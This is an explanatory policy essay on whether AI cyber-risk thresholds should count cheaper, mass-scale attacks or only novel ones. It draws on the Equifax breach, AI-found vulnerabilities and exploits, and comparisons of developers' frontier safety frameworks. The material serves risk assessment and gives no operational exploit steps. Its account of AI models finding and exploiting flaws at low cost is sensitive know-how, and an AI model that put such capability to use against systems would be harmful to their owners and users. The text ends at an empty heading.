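# Should AI cyber harm include cheaper, larger-scale attacks or only new kinds of attack?

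## What is the difference between a cheaper attack and a new kind of attack?

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, disrupt or take something from a computer system without its owner's permission. AI models can now do much of this work, which may make familiar attacks cheaper, faster and more numerous, or may enable attacks that few people, or none, could carry out before. AI developers, evaluators and governments disagree about whether both risks should trigger special precautions or only the second. One well-documented break-in illustrates most of the terms needed to follow this debate.

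### One intrusion, step by step

In 2017 intruders stole the personal records of at least 145.5 million people from Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reconstructs the theft, largely from what Equifax disclosed. On 8 March a US government team published a warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, a free and widely used package for building web applications. Two days later unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems for the flaw and found it on the server behind the portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They broke in with software designed to exploit the flaw, which they had obtained from a source unknown to GAO. They confirmed that the server would run their commands, but took nothing.

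The theft began on 13 May, in what Equifax's officials described as a separate incident. The attackers sent commands through the portal's existing encrypted connections, where they blended in with ordinary traffic, and searched other databases until they found a store of unencrypted usernames and passwords. They used these to get from the portal's 3 databases into 48 unrelated ones. They ran about 9,000 queries, copied the results out in small pieces, and went unnoticed for about 76 days.

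The flaw in Apache Struts was a **vulnerability**, a weakness that an attacker can abuse. The software the intruders brought was an **exploit**, the working code or procedure that abuses it. Someone who is good at finding vulnerabilities may not be good at building exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was good at finding vulnerabilities but almost never managed to exploit them without help.

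A **zero-day** is a vulnerability that the people who could fix it do not know about, or an exploit for one. NIST's *Zero-Day Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, requires only that the vulnerability be "previously unknown", while Anthropic specifies that it must be unknown to the software's developers. The flaw becomes an **n-day** once somebody makes it public, as TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* explains, and it stays dangerous as long as many systems remain unpatched. Attackers used an n-day to breach Equifax. Fortune (2018) reported that the Apache Software Foundation had issued a patch in March, two months before the theft began. Equifax forwarded the government's warning to its administrators, but the mailing list was out of date and missed the people who needed to install the patch.

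This makes the Equifax breach a **known-technique attack**, one that uses methods and vulnerabilities that are already public or in common use. A **novel attack** depends on a vulnerability, method or strategy that defenders did not previously know. Someone who writes a new exploit for an old, public flaw is still carrying out a known-technique attack.

Equifax was also not a **hardened target**, meaning a system that its owners have patched and defended to a high standard. Definitions of hardening differ. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security group, quotes a narrow NIST definition (patch vulnerabilities and turn off unneeded services) but prefers a wider one that includes any process that reduces vulnerabilities or mitigates risk. Several AI companies refer to well-defended systems in their safety rules, yet Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*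 (2026), a report from an association of those companies, found limited agreement on what good protection is. Equifax would not have met even the narrow definition because of the missing patch. An expired certificate had also stopped one of its security devices from inspecting encrypted traffic for about ten months before the breach.

The **attack chain** is the whole sequence from the first scan to the last copied record. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) divides it into seven standard stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The scan of Equifax was reconnaissance, and the 9,000 queries were actions on objectives. A **bottleneck** is a stage hard enough for attackers that it limits how many attacks happen. If AI makes some other stage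 cheaper, the number of attacks may hardly change. Getting the exploit was evidently not a bottleneck at Equifax, since the intruders had it two days after the public warning. Most of the effort described in GAO's account went into searching for data and copying it without getting caught.

### Two scales

An attack's cost and its novelty are separate measurements, and every combination of the two occurs. New attacks have often been expensive because they took scarce experts a long time to develop.

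| | Known technique | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| **Costly** | The Equifax breach: a public flaw, then 76 days of searching and copying | A zero-day that takes experts months to find |
| **Cheap** | A break-in that starts from access bought for a few hundred dollars | An unknown flaw in OpenBSD, which an AI model found in a search costing under $20,000 |

Equifax is in the costly row because of the labour. Nobody has published the attackers' budget.

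Online crime routinely uses attacks that are both known and cheap. Initial access brokers, for example, break into companies and sell the access to other criminals. The average price of such access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, which draws on the annual report of the blockchain research company Chainalysis. That price covers only the break-in, and the buyer still has to carry out the rest of the attack. Part of the fall also reflects lower quality. Darkweb IQ, the firm that collected the prices, described a glut of cheap access of limited use.

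Discovering a zero-day vulnerability can take months of expert research. Rodriguez and colleagues count this among the barriers that have limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

A single ranking hides attacks that are both new and cheap. In early 2026, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic used the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old vulnerability that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen lesser flaws. The run that found the old vulnerability cost under $50, but, as the researchers point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be, so $20,000 is the fairer figure. That is still less than $1,000 per finding.

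These researchers wanted to get the flaws fixed, and finding a flaw is not the same as using it in an attack. But The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that in May 2026 Google identified a zero-day exploit that it believes a criminal group developed with AI and intended for mass use. Google stopped the operation before it started.

Mass use complicates the phrase "cost per attack". Suppose that finding the flaw and building the tools costs *F*, and that attacking one more target with them costs *c*. For an attacker with *n* targets, the average cost per attack is

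*F*/*n* + *c*.

The second term, *c*, is the **marginal cost**. If *F* is $20,000, an attack on a single bank costs slightly more than $20,000, while attacks on 10,000 small firms cost $2 plus *c* each. A zero-day that was expensive to find can therefore be very cheap per victim if it keeps working across all of them. It will probably not stay novel for long. Once defenders notice it and publish the flaw, the zero-day becomes an n-day, and the same code moves from the right-hand column of the table to the left.

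### More attacks, more successes, more harm

The total harm from cyberattacks is the number of attacks, times the share that succeed, times the average harm of a successful attack. Lower costs most directly affect the number of attacks. More attacks don't necessarily cause more damage, though discussions of cheap attacks often assume they do. If attackers respond to lower costs by trying twice as many targets but succeed half as often, total harm stays the same.

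Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment for its release, can become much more common without bringing in much more money. Chainalysis counted 50% more claimed attacks in 2025 than in 2024, but the share of victims who paid fell to 28%, the lowest on record. When it published, Chainalysis had traced about $820 million in payments for 2025, compared with $813 million in its first count for 2024. These first counts tend to grow by about $80 million as more payments come to light.

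Ransom income is a poor measure of harm. A single attack in 2025, on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, did more than $2.5 billion of economic damage, about three times the total ransoms Chainalysis had traced from all victims. That attack counts as only one in a tally, and an average can also mislead because a few very large cases may outweigh thousands of small ones.

Reports of AI-run attacks need the same careful reading. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that one hacker's AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites in the autumn of 2026 and succeeded with those of over 100 companies, at a cost of about $5,000. Reporters could not establish how much data the hacker took.

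### How much of it is due to the AI?

**Uplift** is the improvement in an attacker's results that comes from using the model. It is measured against a **baseline**, which is whatever the attacker would have used otherwise. In the controlled trials that the Frontier Model Forum describes, one group works on a security task with AI help while another uses only existing tools such as search engines. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

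The same test result can look like a new capability, a cheaper way to carry out an existing attack, or almost no change, depending on the baseline. Carlini and colleagues asked two models to write exploits for Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla had already patched. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Compared with the older model, Mythos Preview is far more capable at this task. Compared with a specialist who could presumably have written the same exploits given enough time, it saves hours and wages. If a rival model that anyone can download did just as well, Mythos Preview would add almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

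Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two kinds of uplift. *Capability uplift* improves people's skills, so more of them can launch sophisticated attacks. *Throughput uplift* increases the scale and speed of attacks. This distinction is close to the one between new and cheaper attacks, but not identical. A beginner whom a model guides through an Equifax-style break-in has gained a capability, although the attack itself is not new. "New" may mean new to the attacker or new to the world, so people who agree that new capabilities should count may mean different things.

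### What hangs on the definition

The argument matters in practice because AI companies have set rules for themselves that depend on it. A **frontier safety framework** is a developer's published set of rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. ("Frontier" models are the most advanced of the day.) Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published one that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

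Such rules need a trigger. A company could use the amount of computing power that went into training a model, which is easy to measure but a weak guide to danger. It could use the risk itself, which is the right quantity but very hard to estimate. For cyber risk, most companies use a compromise called a **capability threshold**, a level of ability at which the framework requires more assessment or more safeguards. To set one, a company has to specify which abilities count, so it must decide whether to include those that make existing attacks cheaper or only those that enable new kinds of attack.

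OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows that a company may still release a model that crosses its highest threshold for cyber capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed development and scaled up testing. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. By then, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, and it planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers at first. On 3 September, it released the model with stronger protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

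Anthropic had taken a similar course in April, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners who would use it to secure important software. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to build exploits as a main reason. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking skills of advanced US models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

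Limits on access to a model also affect defenders, because a model that can find a hole for an attacker can find it for the person who wants to close it. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt it, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If the trigger for such safeguards is too broad, they disrupt legitimate work for little benefit, but a trigger that is too narrow allows a dangerous model to be released without them.

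Under the pure cost position, a large enough fall in the cost of attacks that use known techniques should trigger safeguards, even if the model can only do what skilled attackers could already do. Under the pure novelty position, safeguards should wait until a model enables attacks that few or no people could carry out before. Rodriguez and colleagues lean towards the cost position when they call falling costs the primary cyber risk of frontier AI. Most of the companies' frameworks include elements of both positions.

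## What do AI developers' safety frameworks count?

A cyber threshold can contain four kinds of clause. A *cost* clause concerns the money, time or skill that an attack takes. A *scale* clause concerns how many attacks one person or group can run, usually because a model has automated the work. A *novelty* clause requires unknown vulnerabilities or new methods, and a *harm* clause concerns the damage. Companies often put several of these into one sentence, and much of the threshold's meaning can then depend on a word such as "or" or "including".

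To compare the clauses, suppose a model can work through a list of several hundred badly patched companies by itself and repeat the Equifax break-in at each for a few dollars, but never finds a previously unknown flaw. This "bulk model" needs safeguards under the pure cost position but not under the pure novelty position. The frameworks differ on whether it needs them, and Google's has changed on this point over time.

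### OpenAI: from time saved to bottlenecks

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its framework as a beta that December. It rated risk as low, medium, high or critical. A model reached medium if it made attackers more productive by a set amount on key tasks, for example by saving them more than half their time (">2x time saved"). The tasks included turning a known exploit into an attack, moving through a network towards a goal and staying undetected, so the threshold clearly covers faster attacks that use known techniques. OpenAI reasoned that carrying out a cyberattack is a scarce skill, generally learned from experience, so a model that speeds up professionals or stands in for them would improve "the quality or quantity of attacks". The framework explicitly included unsophisticated groups that buy their tools and rely on phishing.

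A Medium score had hardly any consequences, however. OpenAI could release any model that scored Medium or lower after safeguards were applied, and it reserved tailored security measures for models at High and Critical. A model that doubled the speed of an attacker's work could therefore still be released.

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model could reach High in two ways. The first was to develop demonstrations of high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help. OpenAI left out weaker abilities of the kind already cheap on exploit markets, because these did not relieve a real bottleneck for attackers. The second was to carry out whole operations by itself, given a detailed strategy. This second route covers scale, and the bulk model would probably have qualified under it.

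In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dropped the Low and Medium levels because, according to its change log, they "were not operationally involved" in the company's work. The twofold figure was dropped with them. The two remaining levels, High and Critical, come close to the distinction between cheaper and new attacks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the accompanying announcement, describes High capabilities as those that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capabilities as those that could introduce unprecedented ones. Models at either level need safeguards before release. Critical models also need them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

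For cyber, a model is at High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI lists two ways of doing so: automating entire operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. The danger it describes is "automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks", so attacks need not be new to count. Although OpenAI dropped its numerical threshold, it arguably made the rule stricter. Lower costs had counted in their own right only at Medium, where they triggered no requirements, but now they could count at a level that requires safeguards. OpenAI also included easier targets by changing "hardened" to "reasonably hardened", and it no longer required exploits to be of high value.

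The rule's reach depends on whether the two ways introduced by "including" are examples or the whole rule. If they are examples, removing any bottleneck to scaling is enough, and the bulk model is at High. If they are the whole rule, it is less certain that the model is at High. Badly patched companies are not reasonably hardened, so the model would have to qualify the other way, and it is debatable whether noticing that a company has failed to patch a public flaw counts as "discovery". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on a discussion forum, calls the High threshold vague and points to another gap, which is that AI might make human attackers massively more effective well before it automates their work.

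The Critical threshold depends on novelty. A model reaches it by developing working zero-day exploits of every severity level in many hardened, critical systems without human help. It can also reach it by devising and carrying out novel strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI considers novel operations the most serious threat in general because they are "unpredictable and scarce". The bulk model would not reach Critical however many companies it broke into. The 2025 wording is still easier to satisfy than the 2023 wording, which required zero-day exploits "across all software projects".

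Both levels rest on a general test that OpenAI uses to decide which risks to track at all. One of its five criteria is that the risk must be "net new". OpenAI counts an outcome as net new if it would be impossible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" without frontier AI, using tools such as those of 2021. A known kind of attack can therefore qualify if AI makes it much cheaper.

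The severity criterion is a bigger obstacle to counting cheap attacks. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It would take almost 80 attacks as costly as the one on Jaguar Land Rover to reach $200 billion. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it is unclear how that applies to losses that build up over thousands of small break-ins. OpenAI notes that its other safety measures deal with many harms below this threshold.

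### Did OpenAI narrow the rule?

Eight months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), a blog post of 10 December, defined High quite differently. A model reaches High if it can either develop working zero-day exploits that operate remotely against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion ..." aimed at real-world effects. This definition includes neither bottlenecks nor scaling.

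The December wording narrowed the part about vulnerabilities. Under the April wording, an operationally relevant vulnerability could be an n-day, since attackers use those regularly, but the December wording requires a zero-day and a well-defended target. The part about operations became broader in one way, because a model could now qualify by helping people with an operation without automating it, which addresses the objection in the forum post. It also became narrower, because only complex and stealthy intrusions counted. The bulk model would fail the vulnerability part and probably the operations part, because quick raids on badly patched companies don't have to be complex or stealthy.

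The December wording also brought High close to Critical. A model could now reach either level by developing zero-day exploits against strong defences. The main differences were that Critical required exploits of all severity levels, in many critical systems, without human help. If OpenAI had adopted this wording as its rule, it would have had little basis for catching a model that only made simple, known attacks cheaper.

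OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, returns almost exactly to the April wording. The system card matters more than the blog post because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside assessment of the same model, likewise describes High as a cautious stance that OpenAI may take when a model has the potential "to reduce bottlenecks for scaling cyber operations".

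OpenAI's tests are narrower than its rule, though. For the system card, OpenAI looked back at past cyber incidents that had done severe harm by either of the two routes to High, and found that all of them had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. It chose one benchmark for each skill. Although either route is enough under the rule, a model needs excellent results on all three benchmarks to reach High, and even those are not sufficient. A model that was superb at cheap, high-volume attacks but mediocre at finding advanced flaws would therefore not reach High.

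The severe attacks in these incidents took all three skills, but they happened when skilled attackers were scarce and volume was expensive. They are therefore little evidence of what someone could do with volume alone once it costs almost nothing.

Cost does matter in one of the three benchmarks, CVE-Bench, which contains real vulnerabilities in web applications. In OpenAI's version, the model has to find them without a description. OpenAI counts how often a single attempt succeeds. It wants consistency because repeated attempts are easier to detect and because consistency affects how much capability an attacker gets for a given cost. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, against 87% for its predecessor. OpenAI's own experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward, so the benchmark tests whether a model can do ordinary things reliably, and the bulk model would do well on it.

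OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it would revise the framework to reflect the capabilities of future models. Two weeks later, it classified Astra as the first model to reach Critical, the top level, and applied both of the April 2025 conditions unchanged.

### A second set of rules for regulators

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The cyber risk it covers is "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". On a strict reading, an attack must be both large and sophisticated, which would exclude large numbers of crude break-ins. The explanation that follows is looser, since it mentions lower barriers to entry for malicious actors and lists "attack scaling" alongside automated vulnerability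 discovery.

The document sorts models into three tiers. A model that materially helps with operations using known methods belongs in Tier 1, the lowest, even when the operation is a coordinated campaign against several organisations. OpenAI defines Tier 2 by the same removal of bottlenecks as High, and specifies that small organisations are the ones that benefit. Its Tier 2 examples use "and" to connect a greater volume of existing attacks with "technical novelty" in finding vulnerabilities. If a model must do both, one that only increases the volume of existing attacks stays in Tier 1. Tier 3 has the same conditions as Critical.

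This document sets a much lower threshold for harm. The risks it covers include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. The Jaguar Land Rover attack would probably exceed the dollar threshold. But the "single incident" condition is hard to apply to cheap attacks. A thousand break-ins that cost their victims $2 million each add up to $2 billion, but they may count only if someone regards them as one event.

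### Google DeepMind: from cost to harm

Google DeepMind started out closer to the pure cost position than OpenAI ever was. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, set two cyber thresholds, which it called "critical capability levels". A model would reach one of them if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. Google acknowledged that people with little expertise could already carry out such attacks, but was concerned that automation would make them much cheaper and allow attackers to run them at scale, as the bulk model describes.

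The other threshold was for a model that enabled an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. This threshold also covered making attacks easier, in this case by reducing the skill an attacker needs. The 2024 cyber thresholds did not require attacks to be new. For biology, however, Google set a separate level for models that help experts develop novel threats.

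Version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025), published that February, made cost even more prominent. A model reached the first level if it could "drastically reduce the cost" of end-to-end attacks on weakly defended organisations, and full automation was now only an example of how this might happen. The second level required significant help with high-impact attacks, "resulting in overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more", meaning at least a tenfold reduction. The expected attackers also changed from amateurs to fairly well-resourced groups, which could hit governments and critical infrastructure more often if each attack took fewer resources.

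The tenfold test is harder to meet than it may look because it applies to the "overall" cost of an attack. Suppose a high-impact attack costs $1 million, including $300,000 to find and build the exploit. A model that did this part for free would cut the total to $700,000, still far above the $100,000 threshold. To reach the threshold, a model would have to help with nearly the whole attack chain. Such costs are also difficult to measure.

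Google DeepMind recommended fairly mild protection against theft for models that reached either level. It recommended security level 2 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, compared with levels 3 and 4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It reasoned that cyber defence might improve along with attacks, so the net harm from a stolen model was ambiguous.

In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped both the tenfold figure and the separate level for attacks on weakly defended organisations. It has a single cyber threshold, which a model reaches by giving enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

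This is a harm clause. Expected harm depends on how likely attacks are and how bad they would be, so a model can add to it by making severe attacks more frequent or by making them worse. Google has thus moved its threshold from the attacker's costs to the total harm. In principle that is an improvement, because people ultimately care about damage. But Google gives no figure for how much harm is "additional" or what scale is "severe", so two careful assessors could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. They could disagree about the bulk model, for example, because its break-ins might add up to a great deal of damage, but no single one is obviously a high-impact attack.

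The latest version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) introduced a lower category, "tracked capability levels", for risks that are significant but not severe. Cheap attacks with known techniques seem to belong in this category. Google created such levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for AI research and misalignment, but not for cyber. It said it might add more levels.

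### Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 comparison sets out six companies' thresholds as they stood in January. Amazon's is the closest to a pure novelty test. It covers a model that would enable a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations, to discover "new, high-value vulnerabilities" and automate their exploitation. The threshold partly concerns skill, since the person could not have done this alone, but the vulnerabilities also have to be new. A model that only made existing attacks cheaper or larger in scale would not meet it.

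Anthropic's policy counts a model that can significantly enhance or automate "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", a standard based on the quality of the attack and the harm it does. The Frontier Model Forum quotes three examples from the policy: chains of novel zero-day exploits, complex malware, and extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect. The list is open-ended, and the last item does not require a new technique. The Equifax intruders, for example, got in through a publicly known flaw and went unnoticed for 76 days. But they copied data and destroyed nothing, so it is hard to tell whether an automated version of their attack would count as destructive.

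Meta defines outcomes instead of abilities. Two of them involve strong defences or new flaws: the automated compromise of a fully patched corporate network, and the automated exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can find and fix them. The third is widespread economic damage "via scaled long form fraud and scams". Of all the thresholds in the comparison, this one comes closest to counting volume alone, because Meta does not require a new kind of fraud. It is rather odd that a model can cross one of Meta's thresholds by defrauding people en masse but not by breaking into hundreds of badly protected companies.

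Microsoft's framework has four levels. A model reaches Medium if it partly automates low-level phishing for unskilled attackers. It reaches High if it gives meaningful uplift with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example through novel zero-day exploit chains. A model can reach Critical, the highest level, in two ways. The first is to enable well-resourced experts to carry out new and effective strategies against hardened targets. The second requires only meaningful uplift to a low-skilled person's ability to "identify and exploit major vulnerabilities", and does not specify that the vulnerabilities must be unknown. The flaw in Apache Struts was surely major, so on a literal reading the bulk model could reach Critical with known techniques, without crossing the threshold that the comparison gives for Amazon.

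The Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus across these frameworks around models that help non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks and models that can carry out whole attacks on their own. A model could meet either description using known techniques, but the Forum finds that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker. Developers seem to agree less about particular cases, as the bulk model shows. Words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" have no agreed definition, and the Forum's report acknowledges that developers have to use their judgement. The report leaves open whether uplift should be added up across all novice attackers or counted only when it enables a single actor to carry out a large attack, and whether cheap attacks count depends almost entirely on that choice.

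### Cheaper than what?

Two frameworks with identical thresholds could still treat the same model differently if they used different baselines. Amazon's baseline is other publicly available research and tools, and Google's is a world without generative AI. OpenAI's "net new" criterion uses tools such as those available in 2021 as its baseline.

A developer that measures each model against a fixed baseline counts the combined progress of successive models. Suppose that five generations of models each cut the cost of an attack by a third. The fifth makes the attack only a third cheaper than the fourth did, but more than seven times cheaper than it was before the first. If freely available tools keep pace, a developer that updates its baseline with each generation might never find material uplift, even as attacks become very cheap.

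Google and OpenAI consider other developers' models when they decide what safeguards a model needs. Google reasons that the extra risk from releasing its own model is likely to be low if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections. OpenAI may relax its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the other developer. A model can therefore cross a threshold because attacks have become cheaper than they were in 2021, yet be released with weaker safeguards because a rival's model had already lowered the cost of those attacks.

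### Where the numbers went

The table sorts the main thresholds by kind of clause and applies each to the bulk model. The entries for Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft use the January 2026 wording.

| Threshold | What a model must do | Kind of clause | Does the bulk model cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Medium, 2023 | Save attackers time on key tasks (example: more than 2x) | Cost | Yes, with no effect on release |
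| OpenAI High, 2023 | Develop high-value exploits, or run whole operations | Novelty (in part), scale | Probably |
| OpenAI High, 2025 | Remove bottlenecks to scaling | Cost, scale | Probably |
| OpenAI Critical, 2025 | Develop zero-days in many hardened systems, or novel strategies | Novelty | No |
| Google, May 2024 | Automate attacks on weak targets, or enable amateurs to do severe harm | Scale, cost | Yes |
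| Google, February 2025 | Cut costs drastically for weak targets, or tenfold for high-impact attacks | Cost | Yes |
| Google, September 2025 | Add expected harm at severe scale | Harm | Unclear |
| Amazon | Help find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their use | Novelty | No |
| Anthropic | Enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Harm, novelty (in part) | Doubtful |
| Meta | Breach patched networks, exploit zero-days, or enable mass fraud | Scale, novelty, harm | No |
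| Microsoft Critical | Help the unskilled exploit major flaws, or experts use novel strategies | Cost, novelty | Probably |

Only two of these thresholds ever included a figure for the attacker's savings, and OpenAI and Google had removed both figures by the end of September 2025. OpenAI replaced its twofold figure with the question of whether a bottleneck that used to limit attackers no longer does, while Google replaced its tenfold figure with a question about victims.

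The remaining numbers in OpenAI's two documents measure damage, in deaths and billions of dollars, and are harder to compare with a test result than the old ones were. An evaluator can time an attacker with and without a model to see whether the attacker works twice as fast with it. To find out whether the same model could contribute to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, the evaluator also needs to know how many more attacks people would launch if attacks were cheaper, how many of those would succeed, and how much each would cost its victim.

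## How do cheaper attacks turn into more harm?

Someone who attacks computers for money will do so when the expected takings exceed the cost. If *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds, *V* is what a success brings in and *C* is the cost of trying, an attack is worthwhile when

*pV* > *C*.

An attack is worth making only if the prize exceeds *C*/*p*, the cost of the attack divided by its chance of success. If an attack costs $1,000 and works one time in ten, a victim has to be worth more than $10,000 to the attacker. If the cost falls to $100, the victim only has to be worth more than $1,000.

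Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, applies this rule to online crime in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. He includes in *C* the break-in itself, the work of finding suitable victims and turning access into money, and the risk of prison.

Under this rule, cheaper attacks mainly hurt people who were not worth attacking before. If criminals would already attack a bank at a cost of $1,000 per attack, the bank loses no more from a single attack that costs $100, though the criminals make more profit. The extra harm depends on who becomes worth attacking when the cost falls, and on how much they have to lose.

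### Why weak targets escape

Most people online have always been easy to attack, but most have come to no harm. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that this is because a mass attack has to pay on average across everyone it reaches, including all the people it fails against.

Suppose that one person in a hundred uses their dog's name as a bank password, and that a program can find the dog's name for one person in a hundred and the bank username for one in a hundred. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people tried. As Florêncio and Herley point out, other attackers will have the same idea, and if a hundred of them do, they have to share that account. If it holds $100, each attacker earns an average of one ten-thousandth of a cent per person tried. Careful people unintentionally protect careless ones by making the attack unprofitable, but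 only while trying each person costs more than that average.

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many vulnerable companies have also escaped attack because there are too few trained attackers to target them all, partly because people with the right skills can earn a good living legally. They call these companies trailing-edge organisations, meaning that they run old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. Equifax is one of their examples. They cite a UK government finding that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

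**Attacker scarcity** means that the small supply of skilled attackers limits the number of serious attacks. Allodi and Massacci (2015) modeled "work-averse" attackers, who have limited resources and must choose between developing a new exploit and keeping an old one. They expect such attackers to leave most vulnerabilities alone, and they tested the model against attack records from the security company Symantec.

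An expert who spends a week attacking a small firm gives up the profit that week could have earned from a large one, so scarce expertise discourages attacks on small firms. Murphy and Stone expect AI to ease this scarcity by running attacks with little supervision and by letting people with little training launch them. They also expect it to hide the habits and reused tools that help investigators identify attackers, which would reduce the risk of arrest. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that if AI runs entire attacks at machine speed, the number of attacks may come to depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many attackers there are.

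### A worked example

A simple model has one million organisations, each worth between $1,000 and $1 billion to an attacker. Within that range, the share worth more than *x* dollars is 1,000/*x*, so a tenth are worth more than $10,000 and one in a hundred more than $100,000. Attackers can see what each organisation is worth and attack every profitable one once. Each attack has a 10% chance of success, and a successful attacker takes the organisation's whole value.

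When an attack costs $1,000, the cut-off is $10,000 and attackers go after 100,000 organisations. Expected losses are 10% of the combined value of those organisations:

0.1 × 1,000,000 × 1,000 × ln(1,000,000,000 / 10,000) ≈ $1.15 billion,

where ln is the natural logarithm. When the cost falls to $100, attackers go after all one million organisations, but expected losses rise only to $1.38 billion. Ten times as many attacks do 20% more damage.

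The increase is small because the newly targeted organisations are poor. There are 900,000 organisations worth between $1,000 and $10,000, 90,000 worth between $10,000 and $100,000, and so on up to $1 billion. Each group is a tenth the size of the one below it, but its members are ten times richer, so every group adds about $230 million to expected losses. Attackers were already attacking the five richest groups, and the lower cost adds the sixth and poorest group.

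Now suppose the share of organisations worth more than *x* is (1,000/*x*)², which makes rich organisations much rarer. At $1,000 an attack, only 10,000 organisations are worth attacking, and expected losses are $20 million. At $100, attackers target all one million, and expected losses rise to $200 million.

| Share worth more than *x* dollars | Cost per attack | Organisations attacked | Expected losses |
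|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000/*x* | $1,000 | 100,000 | $1.15 billion |
| 1,000/*x* | $100 | 1,000,000 | $1.38 billion |
| (1,000/*x*)² | $1,000 | 10,000 | $20 million |
| (1,000/*x*)² | $100 | 1,000,000 | $200 million |

The same fall in the cost of attacks can raise losses by a fifth or multiply them by ten, depending on how value is spread among the potential victims. If a few organisations hold most of the value, attackers were probably targeting them already, so losses rise less. Losses rise more when small organisations hold most of it, because cheaper attacks then give attackers a large new source of money.

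It is hard to know which case is closer to reality. Herley (2010) says in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth. In the example, about 7% of organisations are worth more than the average in the first case and 25% in the second, so US wealth seems even more concentrated than in the first case. But wealth is only a rough guide to what an attacker can extract, and the amounts companies would pay to reopen their factories might be distributed quite differently.

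### Changing the assumptions

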